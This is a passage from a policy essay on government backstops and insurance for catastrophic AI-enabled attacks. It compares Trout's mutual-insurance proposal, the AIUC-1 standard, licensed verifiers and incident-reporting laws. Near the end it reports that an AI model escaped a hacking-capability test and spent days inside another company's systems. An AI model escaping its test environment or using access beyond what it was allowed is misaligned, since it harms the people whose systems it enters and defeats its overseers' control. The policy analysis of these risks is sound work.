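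For catastrophic risks, Trout wants a different kind of market from the one Schwarcz and Wolff criticize. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), Trout proposes that only the few most advanced developers should have to buy insurance. They would need at least about $2 billion in cover for named catastrophes, including the failure of critical infrastructure. They could not use captives, which are insurers they own, because a subsidiary is unlikely to challenge its parent company.

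Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of this cover might cost 6–10% of the limit each year, and that they would probably not sell much more than $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120–200 million a year. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if developers do not form one.

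Either body would have few customers and enormous losses at stake, so it could justify studying each developer closely. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, as happens in the nuclear industry. Trout notes that Abraham and Schwarcz, who are skeptical of insurers as regulators, accepted in earlier work that specialized insurers can be good at reducing losses.

A mutual might still prefer weak standards. Courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so a body that insures the whole industry can limit claims by keeping normal practice lax. Trout acknowledges this risk and favors liability without proof of fault partly because of it. Trout's precedent is workers' compensation, which in the 1910s made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers then sent safety engineers into factories, and better technology and practices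 halved injury rates between 1926 and 1945.

Even when liability is clear, an attack may never be traced to the AI model that helped carry it out, a problem that matters more for misuse than for accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if an attacker uses AI to find a flaw and write malware, the victim and its insurer may never know that AI was involved. The developer's insurer pays nothing for an untraced attack, so it has no financial reason to prevent one and learns nothing from it. Trout's plan would work better if the mutual also paid a share of the losses from these attacks, because its members would then want one another's safeguards to be strong.

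### AIUC-1 and licensed verifiers

An insurer can rely on a certificate it trusts instead of testing AI systems itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) introduced a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, in 2025 and requires its own insurance customers to meet it. Each agent must reach set scores in quarterly tests by independent testers. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards, none of which sets a minimum score. They liken the difference to measuring a car's stopping distance instead of asking whether it has brakes.

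AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, whereas ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, will probably change about every five years. Frequent revision matters because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that rate it grows by two-thirds in a quarter and eightfold in a year, so a misuse test that was demanding in January could be far too easy by December.

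AIUC-1 is nevertheless the wrong standard for a backstop against AI-enabled attacks. It covers businesses that use agents and has no controls for the developers that supply the underlying models. A bank's certificate may show that its customer-service agent is reliable and secure, but not whether the model behind it would help a criminal break into a water plant. The backstop would need another standard for developers that tests how easily attackers can get past a model's safeguards.

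AIUC has a clear commercial interest in this approach. The report that compares the standards has three authors who work for AIUC, including Trout, the lead author. The report discloses this and describes AIUC-1's disadvantages, and the other authors take no position on AIUC-1's merits. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, argues that AI companies need insurance to win business customers and will adopt safeguards to get it. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, so this argument is also the company's business plan. If a government made AIUC-1 a condition of public cover, it would send customers to one company. It should instead publish its own requirements and accept any standard that meets them.

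CSIS proposes that governments license independent organizations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, funded the CSIS paper. Several legislatures have taken it up:

| | Who grants the license | What verification does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five verifiers | Counts as evidence in civil lawsuits | Law signed in June 2026, pilot starts in July 2027 |
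| Ohio | Attorney general | Creates a presumption that the company is not liable | Bill in committee in August 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Checks large developers every six months | Draft released in June 2026 |

The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2007–08 financial crisis, banks could similarly shop among credit rating agencies for a favorable rating. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public license and that the state bills forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. It adds that insurers relying on a verifier would still be risking their own money.

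These safeguards help, but the developers are still the verifiers' customers. If only five developers need checking, a verifier that fails one of them could lose a fifth of its possible customers. The backstop could solve this by assigning the verifiers itself and paying them from the developers' fees.

Ohio's bill also offers too much in return for a certificate. A plaintiff could defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier, or hidden a serious risk it discovered later. A developer that was merely careless would keep its protection, even after a $20 billion blackout. This would remove most of the incentive for developers to be careful under a backstop that relied on recovery suits. A better reward would be a cap on what a certified developer owes, set high enough that it still has a lot to lose.

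Insurers may also need the government's help to judge the most dangerous models. CSIS cites a complaint from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that underwriters can't see what a model can do when its release is restricted, as with Anthropic's Mythos. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests. A backstop program could use those scores to set fees without publishing the test methods.

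### Sharing data and reporting incidents

Schernberg, again citing RAND's 2025 report, suggests that insurers should have to share standardized data on incidents and claims to join a cyber backstop. The program could hold this data in one repository and use it to improve estimates of future losses. This may be the easiest condition to enforce, since the program could delay paying an insurer until its data were complete. For each attack, the insurer could report which flaw the attackers used, how long a fix had been available, what safeguards the victim had, and whether investigators had found signs of AI use.

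Companies will still worry that plaintiffs could use these reports against them. NASA has run a system since 1976 that addresses a similar problem in aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year. NASA removes the names, and people who file reports get some protection from punishment. CSIS proposes a similar voluntary database for AI, along with compulsory reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure.

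If criminals got past a model's safeguards, the program would have to keep the details secret at least until the developer had fixed the problem, because others could use them to do the same. CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to share than ordinary cyber incidents, since a report that a chatbot made up a medical code is no use to an attacker, but that reasoning does not apply to reports of misuse.

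If the government promises not to use an incident report against the company that filed it, it gives up evidence it might need to recover money from a careless developer. It could limit this protection to reports of near misses and exclude attacks that caused losses. Companies would then have less reason to hide near misses, which are the incidents outsiders are least likely to discover.

Some states already require developers to report serious incidents. According to CSIS, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to do so. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as signed in September 2025, gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also requires large developers to report the risks of their models and the safeguards they use.

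Schwarcz and Wolff report that California's law limits penalties to $1 million, even if over 50 people die or the damage exceeds $1 billion. A developer that might owe billions if investigators traced an attack to its model could decide to risk the penalty and not report the attack. The federal draft would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a report three months late could bring a fine of up to $90 million. For three years, the draft would also override state laws that regulate AI development, though it is unclear whether that would include the Illinois rules.

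A backstop could make these laws more effective by adding a larger penalty. A developer that missed the legal deadline could lose the limit on what it owes after the attack. In return for limited liability, the program could also require developers to keep full logs of incidents and give them to investigators, in addition to notifying a state agency. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had spent almost four days in its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was one of its own models, which had escaped from a test of its hacking ability. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what happened, and CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed to provide one.

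### When to regulate directly

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports by law instead of waiting for insurers to require them. A law applies to every company it covers, including those that do not want insurance. It also does not rely on a threat to withhold help that the government will probably give anyway. A regulator can fine a power company in the same year it skips a recovery drill, while the government may be unable to reclaim money through a backstop until after an attack.

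Regulators would not necessarily know more than insurers about which AI safeguards work, as Schwarcz and Wolff concede. A law may also take years to change, whereas a program can revise its conditions each time policies renew. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* discusses the risk that successful private regulation would leave the government without expertise of its own, but argues that insurers can also test safety rules before governments adopt them, as happened with airbags. Similarly, Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894, published a standard in 1996 for a device that prevents electrical fires, and the national electrical code required the device three years later.

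A law is simpler than conditions on public cover for precautions that experts already agree on, such as keeping a water plant's controls off the public internet. Conditions make more sense where the right standard is still changing, or where a program can reward companies for doing more than the law requires. Congress could also use both for incident reports, with the law setting the deadline and the backstop increasing the penalty for missing it.

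Neither approach gives a government much influence over foreign developers that publish their models' weights. The government can test these models and warn operators about them, but it cannot withhold anything the developers want. American developers could face conditions before releasing weights, but attackers might then switch to foreign models. Strict conditions on domestic developers would still make some attacks harder, particularly if domestic models were several months ahead of foreign ones.

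Conditions on operators help regardless of which model attackers use. For example, a water utility is better prepared for an attack if it can run its pumps by hand. A program that expects open-weight models to keep improving should therefore focus more on operators and use part of the developers' fees to help small utilities meet its requirements.
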